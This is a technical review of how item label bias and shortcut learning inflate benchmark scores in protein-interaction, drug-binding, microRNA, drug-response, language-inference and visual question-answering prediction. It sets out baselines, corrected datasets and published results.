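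The same study tested models on recorded mutations that strengthen or weaken an interaction. Degree doesn't help here, because the model compares the same two proteins with and without the mutation. PLM-interact, TUnA and two older models were all close to random at predicting the direction of the effect. PLM-interact improved markedly after further training on mutations, so sequences contain some of this information, but the model had not learned to use it from training on pairs.

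The older datasets remain in use. *ESM2_AMP*, for example, describes training on PAN with random five-fold cross-validation, though it also uses the gold standard.

### Drugs and proteins

Chatterjee and colleagues compared DeepPurpose with a *configuration model*, which predicts binding only from each molecule's numbers of positive and negative pairs. From their formulas for the two kinds of pair, the log-odds that a recorded pair is positive work out as

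ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b

where a is a number for the small molecule and b is a number for the protein, both fitted to reproduce the counts in the data. This has the same form as the Rasch model for students and questions. It can express that a drug binds to many proteins, but not that it suits one protein in particular.

| Test | DeepPurpose: AUC | Configuration model: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard five-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.86 |
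| New pairs of familiar molecules | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| New proteins, familiar small molecules | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| New proteins and new small molecules | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Holding out the proteins alone made little difference, because the small molecules' degree ratios were still available. When the protein and the small molecule are both new, the configuration model can only score 0.5, like any item-only baseline. DeepPurpose scored slightly higher, 0.60 with a spread of 0.066, so it may have learned a little that applies to new molecules.

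DeepPurpose showed no sign of using chemistry on familiar molecules. Its predictions followed the proteins' degree ratios with a rank correlation of 0.94, and its AUC stayed at 0.85 in the shuffling test. Its area under the precision–recall curve was slightly higher than the configuration model's, 0.65 against 0.61. But shuffling barely changed that score either, so the advantage probably came from something other than chemistry, such as which molecules share partners.

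MolTrans, a model with a more detailed representation of molecular structure, had an AUC of 0.95 on the standard kind of test, which uses familiar molecules. This was well above DeepPurpose. On new molecules, MolTrans scored 0.58, no better than DeepPurpose.

AI-Bind, the system Chatterjee and colleagues propose, changes both the negative examples and the model. To find negatives, they built a network linking each small molecule to the proteins it is known to bind, then counted the links on the shortest path between a molecule and a protein. If drug 1 binds protein 1, protein 1 also binds drug 2, and drug 2 binds protein 2, then drug 1 and protein 2 are at most three links apart. Pairs more than seven links apart had, on average, measured binding too weak to count as binding. The researchers randomly selected pairs seven links apart as training negatives, then removed every molecule that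 still had only one kind of label.

The other change was to learn the molecules' vectors before using any binding data. VecNet, the best version of AI-Bind, uses vectors learned from 19.9 million small molecules and about 547,000 proteins. These vectors reflect which chemical fragments, or which sequences of three amino acids, tend to occur together. A small network then learns to predict binding from a small molecule's vector and a protein's vector, so it has useful descriptions even of molecules with no binding records.

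On new molecules in the new dataset, VecNet had an AUC of 0.745. DeepPurpose, retrained with the same negatives, scored 0.642, MolTrans 0.619 and the configuration model 0.50. Since VecNet and DeepPurpose used the same negatives, VecNet's lead of 0.10 comes from its pretrained vectors or its design.

With both models on the new data, VecNet improves on DeepPurpose by 16% in AUC and 25% in area under the precision–recall curve. The paper reports larger improvements of 24% and 74%, which match a comparison of VecNet on the new data with DeepPurpose on the old data. The old data has a smaller share of positive pairs, and the configuration model's area under the precision–recall curve is also lower there (0.30, against 0.47 on the new data).

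The new negatives did not remove the shortcut for familiar molecules. When at least the small molecule was familiar, all the models, including the configuration model, performed similarly. The test negatives may also be unusually easy, because in addition to measured non-binders they include pairs at least 11 links apart, which probably belong to very different families of molecules.

Chatterjee and colleagues also checked VecNet's predictions for proteins involved in COVID-19 with docking simulations, which estimate how tightly two molecules can fit together. In the simulations, 74 of 84 top-ranked pairs met the cut-off for binding. But the cut-off was lenient, at −1.75 kilocalories per mole (lower means tighter). The median for the bottom-ranked pairs was −3.0, so most of those passed too. The median for the top-ranked pairs was −7.65, which is better evidence that the ranking was informative.

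Researchers still commonly balance only the dataset as a whole, which can leave item label bias in place. *Drug-Target Interaction Prediction via Hierarchical Sequential Cross-Attention* (2026) evaluates its model on the standard datasets Davis, BIOSNAP and BindingDB. It resamples the Davis and BindingDB training data to equal numbers of binding and non-binding pairs, and describes BIOSNAP, which already has equal numbers, as free of imbalance bias.

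Testing on new drugs alone is not a sufficient safeguard either. *Where Black-box Drug-Target Interaction Prediction Models Look* (2026) reports that in the Gao dataset, only about 30% of the test drugs also occur in training, but about 90% of the test proteins do. Some of those proteins have more than 1,000 recorded partners. The configuration model scored 0.77 when one molecule in each pair had appeared in training, which suggests that degree could still be useful on such a test.

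### MicroRNAs

Some experiments physically join a microRNA to the site it binds and read both sequences together, which gives many positive pairs but no negative ones. Researchers often made negatives by pairing real binding sites with random microRNAs. A microRNA that is common among the positives is therefore much rarer among the negatives, so its degree ratio is high.

*miRBench* (Sammut, Gresova and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias with a decision tree that was given only the microRNA, as counts of its three-letter subsequences. Without the binding site, the tree could not learn binding rules. Its average precision, a measure similar to the area under the precision–recall curve, was about 0.75 on Hejret2023 and 0.85 on miRAW, both widely used datasets. Chance level is 0.5 when half the pairs are positive. On a third dataset, whose makers had controlled how often each microRNA occurred,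 the tree scored 0.43.

To correct the bias, Sammut and colleagues made new negatives by keeping the microRNAs and changing the binding sites. For each family of related microRNAs, they chose as many negative sites as positive ones, avoiding sites similar to the family's known targets. The microRNA-only tree then scored 0.39 on Hejret2023. A tree that received only the binding site scored 0.50, so the new negatives had not shifted the bias to the binding sites.

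The score of 0.39 is below chance because each microRNA has equal numbers of positive and negative pairs across the whole dataset, but not within the training and test parts. Suppose a microRNA has 50 positive and 50 negative pairs, and 42 of the positives and 38 of the negatives fall in the training data. The tree learns that this microRNA is slightly more likely to bind than not. The test data contain the other 8 positives and 12 negatives, so the tree's guess is wrong more often than right.

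They then compared existing tools on the original and corrected versions of the Hejret2023 test set.

| Tool | Original test: average precision | Corrected test: average precision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained on the original Hejret2023 | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| CnnMirTarget | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.10 |
| TargetNet | 0.66 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| miRBind | 0.87 | 0.80 | −0.07 |
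| Interaction Aware Model | 0.77 | 0.74 | −0.03 |
| TargetScanCNN | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| RNAcofold | 0.77 | 0.74 | −0.03 |

RNAcofold calculates how strongly two RNA molecules should bind and was not trained on such datasets, so its fall of 0.03 must come from random variation or a change in the difficulty of the pairs. If we subtract that 0.03, the bias probably accounts for about 0.09 of the convolutional network's score. Correcting the bias also swapped the top two tools, with miRBind moving ahead of the convolutional network. CnnMirTarget, TargetNet and miRBind were not trained on Hejret2023, but all three were trained on an older dataset from the same type of cell, with a similar mix of microRNAs.

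Sammut and colleagues also built a test set that exaggerates the bias by keeping, for each microRNA, only the examples with its more common label. The convolutional network scored 0.99 on it. RNAcofold's score also rose, from 0.77 to 0.86, so a higher score on this test set does not prove that a model learned the bias.

Retraining the same convolutional network on corrected data raised its score on the corrected test from 0.77 to 0.86. The biased data had apparently limited what the network could learn, as well as inflating its score. Other changes may have contributed to the gain, since the original training set had ten negatives for every positive and the corrected one had equal numbers. The negatives for training and testing also came from the same procedure, so the network may have learned some of their peculiarities.

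A test on microRNA families absent from the training data is more convincing, because a model can't have learned their average labels. The original network scored 0.71, the retrained one scored 0.78, and a version trained on a new corrected dataset with 1.25 million positive pairs scored 0.81.

Two models from 2026 used the large corrected dataset. *miRBind2 enables sequence-only prediction of miRNA binding and transcript repression* (Čechák, Tzimotoudis and colleagues, 2026) gave its network every combination of letters from the microRNA and the site, while the earlier network's input showed only whether two letters matched. On three test sets, miRBind2 scored 0.85 to 0.86 and the earlier network scored 0.84. On unseen families, the scores were 0.83 and 0.81. These gains are small, and some may come from careful tuning, which the earlier network never had, but they can't come from differences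 in how often each microRNA binds.

*MiRformer* (Gu, Chen and Li, 2026) reports a transformer that scored 0.82 to 0.83 on the same three tests but only 0.70 on unseen families. The earlier network's score fell by only 0.03 on those families. Correcting the label frequencies stops a model from using a microRNA's average label to predict binding, but the model can still learn binding patterns that apply only to the families it has seen.

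### What better negatives leave open

*From Binding Sites to Target Genes* (Sammut, Zacharopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways of making negative examples, each of which depends on its own assumptions. Shuffled sequences are artificial, and random stretches of RNA may differ in composition from real binding sites. Pairing a microRNA with the sites of other microRNAs, as miRBench does, uses only real sequences but treats any pair that the experiment did not detect as non-binding, even though some of those pairs may bind. The gold-standard protein dataset has the same weakness, especially for hubs, which need the most negatives and may have unrecorded partners.

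Both corrected benchmarks also contain equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, although most possible pairs of molecules don't bind. Their scores are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how many false positives a laboratory would get from screening every possible pair.

Balancing how often each item appears in positive and negative examples can leave a different easy rule in place. Gu and colleagues gave each microRNA equal numbers of both for MiRformer's initial training. But all of the positives and none of the negatives contained a *seed match*, a run of at least six letters that pairs with the start of the microRNA. A model could learn to detect only the match, and the best version reached 99% accuracy on validation data. On miRBench, where negatives may contain seed matches, MiRformer's average precision was 0.73 to 0.77 before retraining. A seed match is not an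 item shortcut, because it depends on both molecules and does promote binding. But Sammut and colleagues found standard seed matches in only 30% to 44% of the positive pairs in their three collections.

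## What remains of drug-response prediction once drug averages are removed?

Once researchers subtract each drug's average effect, the best model in a large 2026 comparison explains about a fifth of the remaining variation among new cancer cell lines. For drugs not in the training data, no model in the comparison explains more than a negligible amount.

A *cell line* is a population of cells, here usually from one patient's tumour, that a laboratory can keep growing. Laboratories expose hundreds of cell lines to hundreds of drugs at several concentrations and measure how many cells survive. They fit a curve to the results for each pair of cell line and drug, and read off the IC50, the concentration that halves survival. Most models predict the natural logarithm of this concentration, ln IC50. A lower value means the drug halves survival at a lower concentration.

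The drug is the item and the cell line is the context. Models usually take as input the cell line's mutations or its *gene expression*, the activity levels of thousands of genes. Many represent the drug as a SMILES string, which encodes its chemical structure as text. As in binding prediction, this string also identifies the drug. Because the label is a number, item label bias means that some drugs have a much lower average ln IC50 than others.

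These differences are large because drugs act at very different concentrations and laboratories choose the range to test accordingly. *The specification game* (2025) reports that in GDSC, a widely used dataset, the correlation between the IC50 and the highest concentration tested is 0.66, and 62% of the IC50 values lie above that concentration, so they come from extending the fitted curve beyond the measurements.

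### The additive baseline

Papers usually score predictions by their correlation with the measured values or by R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a measured value, ŷ is the prediction, and ȳ is the mean of the measured values. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a model that does worse than predicting the mean scores below 0.

The *additive baseline* predicts

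ŷ = μ + (drug mean − μ) + (cell-line mean − μ)

where μ is the overall mean and all three means come from the training data. Like the configuration model for binding, it can't express that a drug suits one cell line in particular. For a new cell line it has no cell-line mean, so it predicts the drug mean.

An invented example shows how a model can get a high score without having learned anything about how cell lines differ in their response to a drug. Each table cell gives the measured ln IC50, then the prediction.

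| Drug | Cell line A | Cell line B | Cell line C | Cell line D | Correlation within the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5, −5 | −5, −3 | −3, −5 | −3, −3 | 0 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 |

The *pooled* correlation, computed over all twelve pairs, is 0.91, and R² is 0.83. Both values come entirely from the drugs' averages of −4, 0 and 4. Predicting just those averages would raise R² to 0.91, because the model's predictions for individual cell lines only add error.

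Real data show much the same pattern. In *The specification game*, a model with no information about new cell lines had a pooled correlation of 0.85 but a within-drug correlation of zero. Adding gene expression and protein measurements raised the pooled correlation only to 0.87 but the within-drug correlation to 0.33, so a pooled score can also hide a real improvement.

### What DrEval measured

Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026), two of whom had earlier tested the protein-interaction models, compared three published models with simpler methods in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*. The team trained the models mainly on CTRPv2, which has about 400,000 response curves but only 886 cell lines and 545 drugs. A model that must generalise to new drugs therefore has at most 545 drugs to learn from.

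They first measured how far averages alone would go on a random split of the pairs.

| Prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Overall mean | 0.000 |
| Mean of the cell line's tissue | 0.025 |
| Cell-line mean | 0.060 |
| Drug mean | 0.675 |
| Additive baseline (drug and cell-line means) | 0.736 |

The remaining 26% of the variance includes measurement noise as well as any effects specific to particular pairs of drug and cell line. About half the tested models were not significantly better than the additive baseline.

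To measure what a model adds, Bernett and colleagues use residual scoring, with the additive baseline as the part to subtract and R² as the measure of agreement. The subtraction leaves the model's errors unchanged and only shrinks the variation it gets credit for explaining. If the baseline's errors average zero, the result is

normalised R² = 1 − (1 − R²) / (1 − R² of the baseline)

For example, a model with an R² of 0.80 on the random split would have a normalised R² of 1 − 0.20/0.264, or 0.24.

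The researchers used four ways of dividing the data, each suited to a different use.

| Test set | Use it imitates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Filling gaps in a partly finished screen | DIPK's correlation is 0.91 pooled and 0.56 within drugs |
| New cell lines | Choosing treatment for a new patient | Normalised R² is 0.11 for DIPK and 0.19 for a random forest |
| New tissues | Finding new uses for existing drugs | Normalised R² is below 0.08 for every model |
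| New drugs | Designing drugs | R² is about 0, and no model is significantly better than the baseline |

On new cell lines, no model beat the tuned random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The models included DIPK, a deep network that combines gene expression, gene interaction data, and a learned encoding of the drug's structure.

Even 0.19 may overstate how well the random forest matches drugs to cell lines. The baseline has no mean for a new cell line, so subtracting it removes only the drug means and leaves in each cell line's general sensitivity. On the random split, adding cell-line means raised R² from 0.675 to 0.736, which is 19% of the variance the drug means left unexplained. A model that predicted each new cell line's general sensitivity perfectly, and nothing else, would therefore have a normalised R² of about 0.19. The random forest may have learned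 more than general sensitivity, but its identical score isn't evidence that it did.

Part of what the model learned was tissue type. Its normalised correlation fell from 0.43 on new cell lines to 0.29 on new tissues, while the ordinary scores, which mostly reflect drug averages, hardly changed.

The same caution applies to DIPK's within-drug correlation of 0.56. On a random split, a model can learn each cell line's average response from its responses to other drugs. *The specification game* found that in GDSC these averages alone gave a within-drug correlation of about 0.50. The datasets differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. But when Bernett and colleagues removed the drug and cell-line averages from DIPK's predictions on the random split, only a weak signal remained.

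The comparison includes no transformers, and the researchers acknowledge that their simple search over settings may have left the deep networks poorly tuned. In its announcement of the study, *Paper published in Nature Communications*, the research group BIONETS counted over 100 papers on such models in 2025 and wrote that rigorous evaluation had found none that "actually works". The study tested only three published models, too few to support such a broad conclusion.

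### Does reading the chemical formula help?

Branson, Cutillas and Bessant (2025), in *Understanding the sources of performance in deep drug response models reveals insights*, retrained three deep models on GDSC2, the newer part of GDSC. The models differ mainly in how they process the drug. tCNNS uses convolutions, GraphDRP uses a graph of the molecule's atoms, and DeepTTA uses a transformer on pieces of the SMILES string. They also made a version of DeepTTA that replaces the transformer with a *marker* for each drug, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in a position reserved for that drug. The marker identifies the drug but contains no chemical information.

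The table gives their results on new cell lines. "Within cell lines" means they scored each cell line separately across all drugs and then averaged the scores, as is usual in this field.

| Model | Description of the cell line | R² within cell lines | R² within drugs | Correlation within drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tCNNS | Mutations and gene copy numbers | 0.61 | −0.21 | 0.16 |
| GraphDRP | Mutations and gene copy numbers | 0.60 | −0.26 | 0.22 |
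| Drug average | None | 0.64 | −0.01 | undefined |
| DeepTTA with markers | Gene expression | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| DeepTTA | Gene expression | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Drug averages account for most of every model's score within cell lines, and tCNNS and GraphDRP score lower than the averages alone. DeepTTA makes better use of the cell-line context than the older models do. Its within-drug correlation is more than twice theirs, and a drug's average can't contribute to that correlation, so the averages don't explain DeepTTA's lead.

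The improvement came from gene expression rather than the transformer, since replacing the transformer with markers did not reduce performance. When Branson and colleagues gave tCNNS and GraphDRP the same expression data, both beat the drug average, and markers again worked as well as the chemical structures. Bernett and colleagues also found gene expression valuable, and adding mutations, copy numbers and DNA methylation to a random forest that used it did little to improve predictions.

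On random pairs, a network that received only markers identifying the drug and the cell line had an R² of 0.880, higher than DeepTTA (0.866), GraphDRP (0.856) and tCNNS (0.828). Branson and colleagues conclude that the published models gained nothing from biology or chemistry on this test. The models may still have used more than drug averages, because even a network given only markers can learn which drugs tend to work on the same cell lines, much as a binding model can learn which molecules share partners.

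In *Drug response prediction* (2025), Tran and Klau report similar results for TGSA, a network that had ranked first in earlier comparisons. On random pairs from GDSC2, its average error was 0.937 with molecular graphs and 0.935 with drug markers. On new cell lines, it did no better than a simple network with no drug features and a separate output for each drug.

Tran and Klau also found that repeated measurements of the same IC50 in GDSC2 had an average correlation of only 0.56. This noise has little effect on a pooled score because drugs differ so much from one another, but it limits how well any model can predict how different cell lines respond to the same drug.

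Markers don't help with a new drug, so a model has to rely on the drug's chemistry. In *The specification game*, a rule that predicted the highest concentration tested for each new drug had a pooled correlation of 0.61, better than any model that lacked this information. The rule relies on the judgement of the people who designed the experiment, and it can't predict how cell lines differ in their response to the same drug. The paper recommends predicting the area under the dose–response curve instead of the IC50, because that area is scaled to the tested range. (Papers often call this area "AUC", which is also the name of an unrelated ranking metric.) Drugs still differ more than cell lines on this measure, but the gap is smaller than with the IC50.

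### Replacing IC50 with a yes-or-no label

Branson and colleagues suspected that fitting noise in the exact IC50 values kept models from learning useful chemistry. They therefore converted each value to a yes-or-no label and built BinaryET, which combines gene expression with a transformer for the SMILES string. On new cell lines, BinaryET had a within-drug AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.747 for DeepTTA retrained on the same labels and 0.5 for the drug average.

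They then replaced the drug transformer with markers to see whether the chemistry had helped.

| AUC of BinaryET | With SMILES | With drug markers |
|---|---|---|
| New cell lines, within drugs | 0.771 | 0.76 |
| New cell lines, within cell lines | 0.931 | 0.928 |
| New cell lines, pooled | 0.916 | 0.913 |
| Random pairs | 0.947 | 0.946 |

The SMILES version scored higher every time, and Branson and colleagues conclude that binary labels let the model learn useful chemical features. But the largest difference, about 0.01 within drugs, is no bigger than the variation between training runs of the marker version. Pretraining the drug transformer on up to 77 million SMILES strings did not improve results over training it from scratch.

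Binary labels don't remove the shortcut either. The drug average still beat tCNNS and GraphDRP, both when the researchers scored the models within cell lines and when they pooled all the pairs.

### What drug averages are good for

A drug average is a reasonable first guess for ranking known drugs on a new cell line. Drugs that are strong in general tend to be strong on any given cell line, and in GDSC the ranking by average has a correlation of about 0.885 with the measured values within a cell line. The additive baseline is also sensible for filling gaps in a screen that has tested every drug and every cell line at least a few times. A more complicated model is worth using there only if it predicts better than the additive baseline.

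Drug averages give every patient the same ranking of drugs, so they can't help a doctor decide which of several patients should receive a particular drug. That decision depends on how patients differ in their response to the same drug. A drug that ranks well because of its low IC50 also isn't necessarily a better treatment. It may simply work at lower doses, or be just as toxic to healthy cells.

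### Do newer models report the baseline?

Many papers report too little to separate a model's contribution from the drug averages. *Foundation models and deep learning for cancer drug response prediction* (Sada Del Real, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 models with the scores their developers reported. For 16 of them, the list shows no score for individual drugs. One of these is TxGemma, a large language model that takes the drug's SMILES string and a text description of the cell line. Its developers reported a pooled correlation on a random split.

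The newest papers vary in how they evaluate their models. In *GCNPath*, Yoon and Lee (2026) compare their network with other deep models and with two conventional machine-learning baselines. They also calculate rank correlations for individual drugs, mainly to study why some drugs are easier to predict than others.

*Essentiality-driven prediction of anticancer drug responses in preclinical and clinical contexts* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepEEAA, which has an R² of 0.764 on new cell lines, pooled over 1,813 drugs. The main article compares DeepEEAA with other deep networks and three conventional methods, but gives neither a drug-average baseline nor a within-drug score. Drug means alone reached 0.675 on CTRPv2, but they could score higher or lower on DeepEEAA's data, which combine several screens.

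The network could easily learn the drug averages. For each pair of drug and cell line, it receives 20 numbers, four for each of five genes. Two of the four measure how active the gene is in the cell line and how much the cells depend on it. The other two are the drug's predicted affinity for the gene's protein and the strength of the drug's association with the gene. The drug's numbers are the same for every cell line, so together they can identify the drug. The researchers had also calculated the associations from all the data, including the test cell lines. Without the associations, R² was 0.735.

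Cui, Du and colleagues also tested the system's recommendations in the laboratory. It selected four drugs for a lung cancer cell line outside the training data. The researchers set aside two that were highly toxic to cell lines in general, including normal ones. A ranking by drug averages would also tend to favour such drugs. In mice, the other two reduced tumour volume by 26% and 56% compared with untreated animals. The experiment had no comparison group treated with drugs chosen by their averages, so it can't show whether tailoring the choice to the cell line made a difference.

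## What did it do to benchmarks for language inference and questions about images?

On the best-known benchmarks for language inference and questions about images, models that received only part of the input scored far above simple guessing. When researchers tested models that received the whole input on examples where item label bias helped less, every score fell, but the better models usually kept their lead. Most of this evidence dates from 2015 to 2020 and concerns models trained on each benchmark's own training set. Audits from 2026 found similar shortcuts in collections of fake news, and in one of them the stronger model fell behind the weaker one.

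### When the item is a word or the opening of a question

Whole sentences seldom recur in these benchmarks, so the item here is a word in a sentence or the first few words of a question. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measure how strongly a word w points to a label l as

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

This is the counterpart of a question's average in knowledge tracing. But a sentence contains many words, so an item-only baseline has to combine several such averages, and researchers usually train a small text classifier to do it. The inference dataset SciTail does have items in the strict sense, because the same sentence can be paired with several others.

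### What the hypotheses give away

In language inference, the three possible labels for a premise and a hypothesis are entailment, contradiction and neutral. The makers of SNLI showed paid online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked each worker to write three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. Every premise therefore appears once with each label, so the premise alone gives almost no information about the label, but the hypothesis alone gives much more.

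Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier using only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues did the same with a neural network. The table compares their results with always guessing the most common label and with the best full models of the time. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as the training data ("matched") and one with different kinds.

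| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues | Best full model in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 83.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. On six, it beat always guessing the most common label. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written the hypotheses themselves. On SciTail, the dataset with true repeats, it scored 66.6%, compared with 60.0% for guessing the most common label.

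On the SPR dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis was right 86.6% of the time, while the best published model that also saw the premise was right 80.6% of the time. Many SPR hypotheses are statements such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, since the model is using facts about the world. Even so, a high score on SPR is weak evidence that a model can draw inferences from a premise.

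The cue words in SNLI arose more by accident. In the sentences Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". An easy way to contradict a caption about an activity is to write that the person is asleep. "Cat" also indicates contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs. "Tall" and "because" indicate neutral, since workers often added a detail or a reason that the caption didn't mention. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "guitar" with "instrument".

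The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Gururangan and colleagues point out that in the official example, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors" for entailment, and the neutral sentence added the purpose "to catch a stick". No single word accounts for much of the result. Each of the five strongest contradiction cues in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier must be combining many weak cues.

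Some of the clues are not item label bias. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median length of nine words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. In the FN+ dataset, false hypotheses are often ungrammatical because the dataset's makers swapped in unsuitable words automatically. A hypothesis-only model can use length and grammar, but neither is a recurring item with its own label average. Another clue is word overlap, which a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect because it requires both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

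### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two to see how much full models depended on these clues. They labelled the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard". They then tested three leading neural networks, DAM, ESIM and DIIN, which they had trained on the ordinary training data.

| Model | SNLI: all | SNLI: easy | SNLI: hard | MNLI matched: all | MNLI matched: easy | MNLI matched: hard |
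|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| DIIN's lead over DAM (points) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the clues and that most of their success comes from the easy examples. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because easy examples make up 67% of the SNLI test set. A model that did equally well on easy and hard examples would get 67% of its correct answers from easy ones, and DIIN got about 72%.

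The hard scores are also difficult to interpret as a measure of true ability. The hard examples were chosen so that the hypothesis-only classifier scores 0% on them, so a model that gives the wording some reasonable weight will also lose accuracy, as it would on a balanced test set. Some of the hard examples may also be ambiguous. But a model that ignored the premise could hardly have reached 73% on them.

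The three models rank in the same order on the full and hard sets, and DIIN's lead is larger on the hard set. The clues therefore raised all three scores but did not create DIIN's advantage. If anything, they made it look smaller, because all the models did well on the easy examples. On the mismatched MNLI test, DAM was slightly ahead of ESIM on the easy examples (85.7% against 85.2%), although it was behind on the full set and on the hard examples. DIIN led on both the easy and hard examples, so its gain on one did not come at the expense of the other.

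Removing the easy examples would not have produced a clean dataset. If researchers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with "no" would mostly be neutral or entailed, and the word would become a clue to those labels instead. Models can also learn useful facts from some easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across the labels, which is the idea behind a balanced test set.

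Ravuru and Srivastava found in 2026 that negation and word overlap are still clues to the label in MNLI, using a language model to propose patterns from examples without their labels. The odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present as when it is absent. In their editing test, BERT relied on clues to contradiction that RoBERTa, trained on the same examples, did not use. Researchers also still use hypothesis-only models to train full models to rely less on such clues, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

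### Answering questions without the picture

The first large benchmark for questions about images had a similar problem. For *VQA*, Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) collected about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs and had ten people answer each one. An answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it. The table shows how well models and people did with and without the image.

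| | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7% | 70.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Most common answer for the type of question | 37.5% | 71.0% | 35.8% | 9.4% |
| Network, question only | 50.4% | 78.4% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Network, question and image | 57.8% | 80.5% | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| People, question only | 40.8% | 67.6% | 25.8% | 21.2% |
| People, question and image | 83.3% | 95.8% | 83.4% | 72.7% |

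Adding the image improved the network's score by 13 points on "other" questions, such as those about colours or sports, but by only two on yes/no and number questions. When neither saw the image, the network beat people by almost ten points. The network had learned from the training data which answers are common in this dataset, while people had only common sense. Part of its lead may also come from learning the usual wording of answers, since an answer had to match exactly.

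*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives several examples of lopsided answers. "Tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many", and "yes" for 98% of those that begin "Is there a clock". The people who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs, and they seldom asked about a clock tower, for example, unless they could see one.

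Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced the answers to each question, not just the overall numbers of "yes" and "no". They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about twice as many image-question pairs as the original VQA dataset. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

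The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers could not find a suitable photograph, often because the object was too small or the alternative was too rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the old one.

Goyal and colleagues tested three full models and a question-only model on the old and new data.

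| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, balanced test | Balanced training, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Simple network with image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

All four models lost six or seven points when only the test set changed, and their order stayed the same. The question-only model's drop can only have come from the changed mix of questions and answers, and the full models dropped by about as much. Item label bias had therefore added several points to every model's score, but it doesn't explain why MCB was ahead. MCB's lead over the simple network grew from 6.0 points to 6.7 when the test set changed, and to 7.5 when the models were also trained on the balanced data.

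Training on balanced data also changed what a model learned, though not by much. The share of pairs in which HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both photographs fell from 59.9% to 49.4%, and the share in which it got both right rose from 13.5% to 17.7%. The balanced training set was twice as large, which probably helped.

### A test with the answers reversed

Answers in VQA v2 still have similar frequencies in the training and test sets, so a model can gain from whatever bias remains. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made the frequencies differ in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They grouped questions that share an opening and an answer, then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. If "What color is the" with the answer "white" goes into training, the test set might have the same opening with the answer "black". They made a new split from each version of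 VQA and called the splits VQA-CP, for "changing priors". The table gives the version 2 results for models retrained on each split.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the type of question | 32.1% | 8.8% | 23.3 |
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% | 27.1 |
| Simple network with image | 51.6% | 19.7% | 31.9 |
| NMN | 51.6% | 27.5% | 24.2 |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% | 27.1 |
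| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% | 23.4 |

Accuracy falls much more on VQA-CP than on the balanced test because VQA-CP is skewed towards answers that were rare in training. On yes/no questions, all the full models scored between 34% and 41%, worse than random guessing. Even a model that used the image well would lose accuracy on VQA-CP if it fell back on the most common training answer when the image was unclear.

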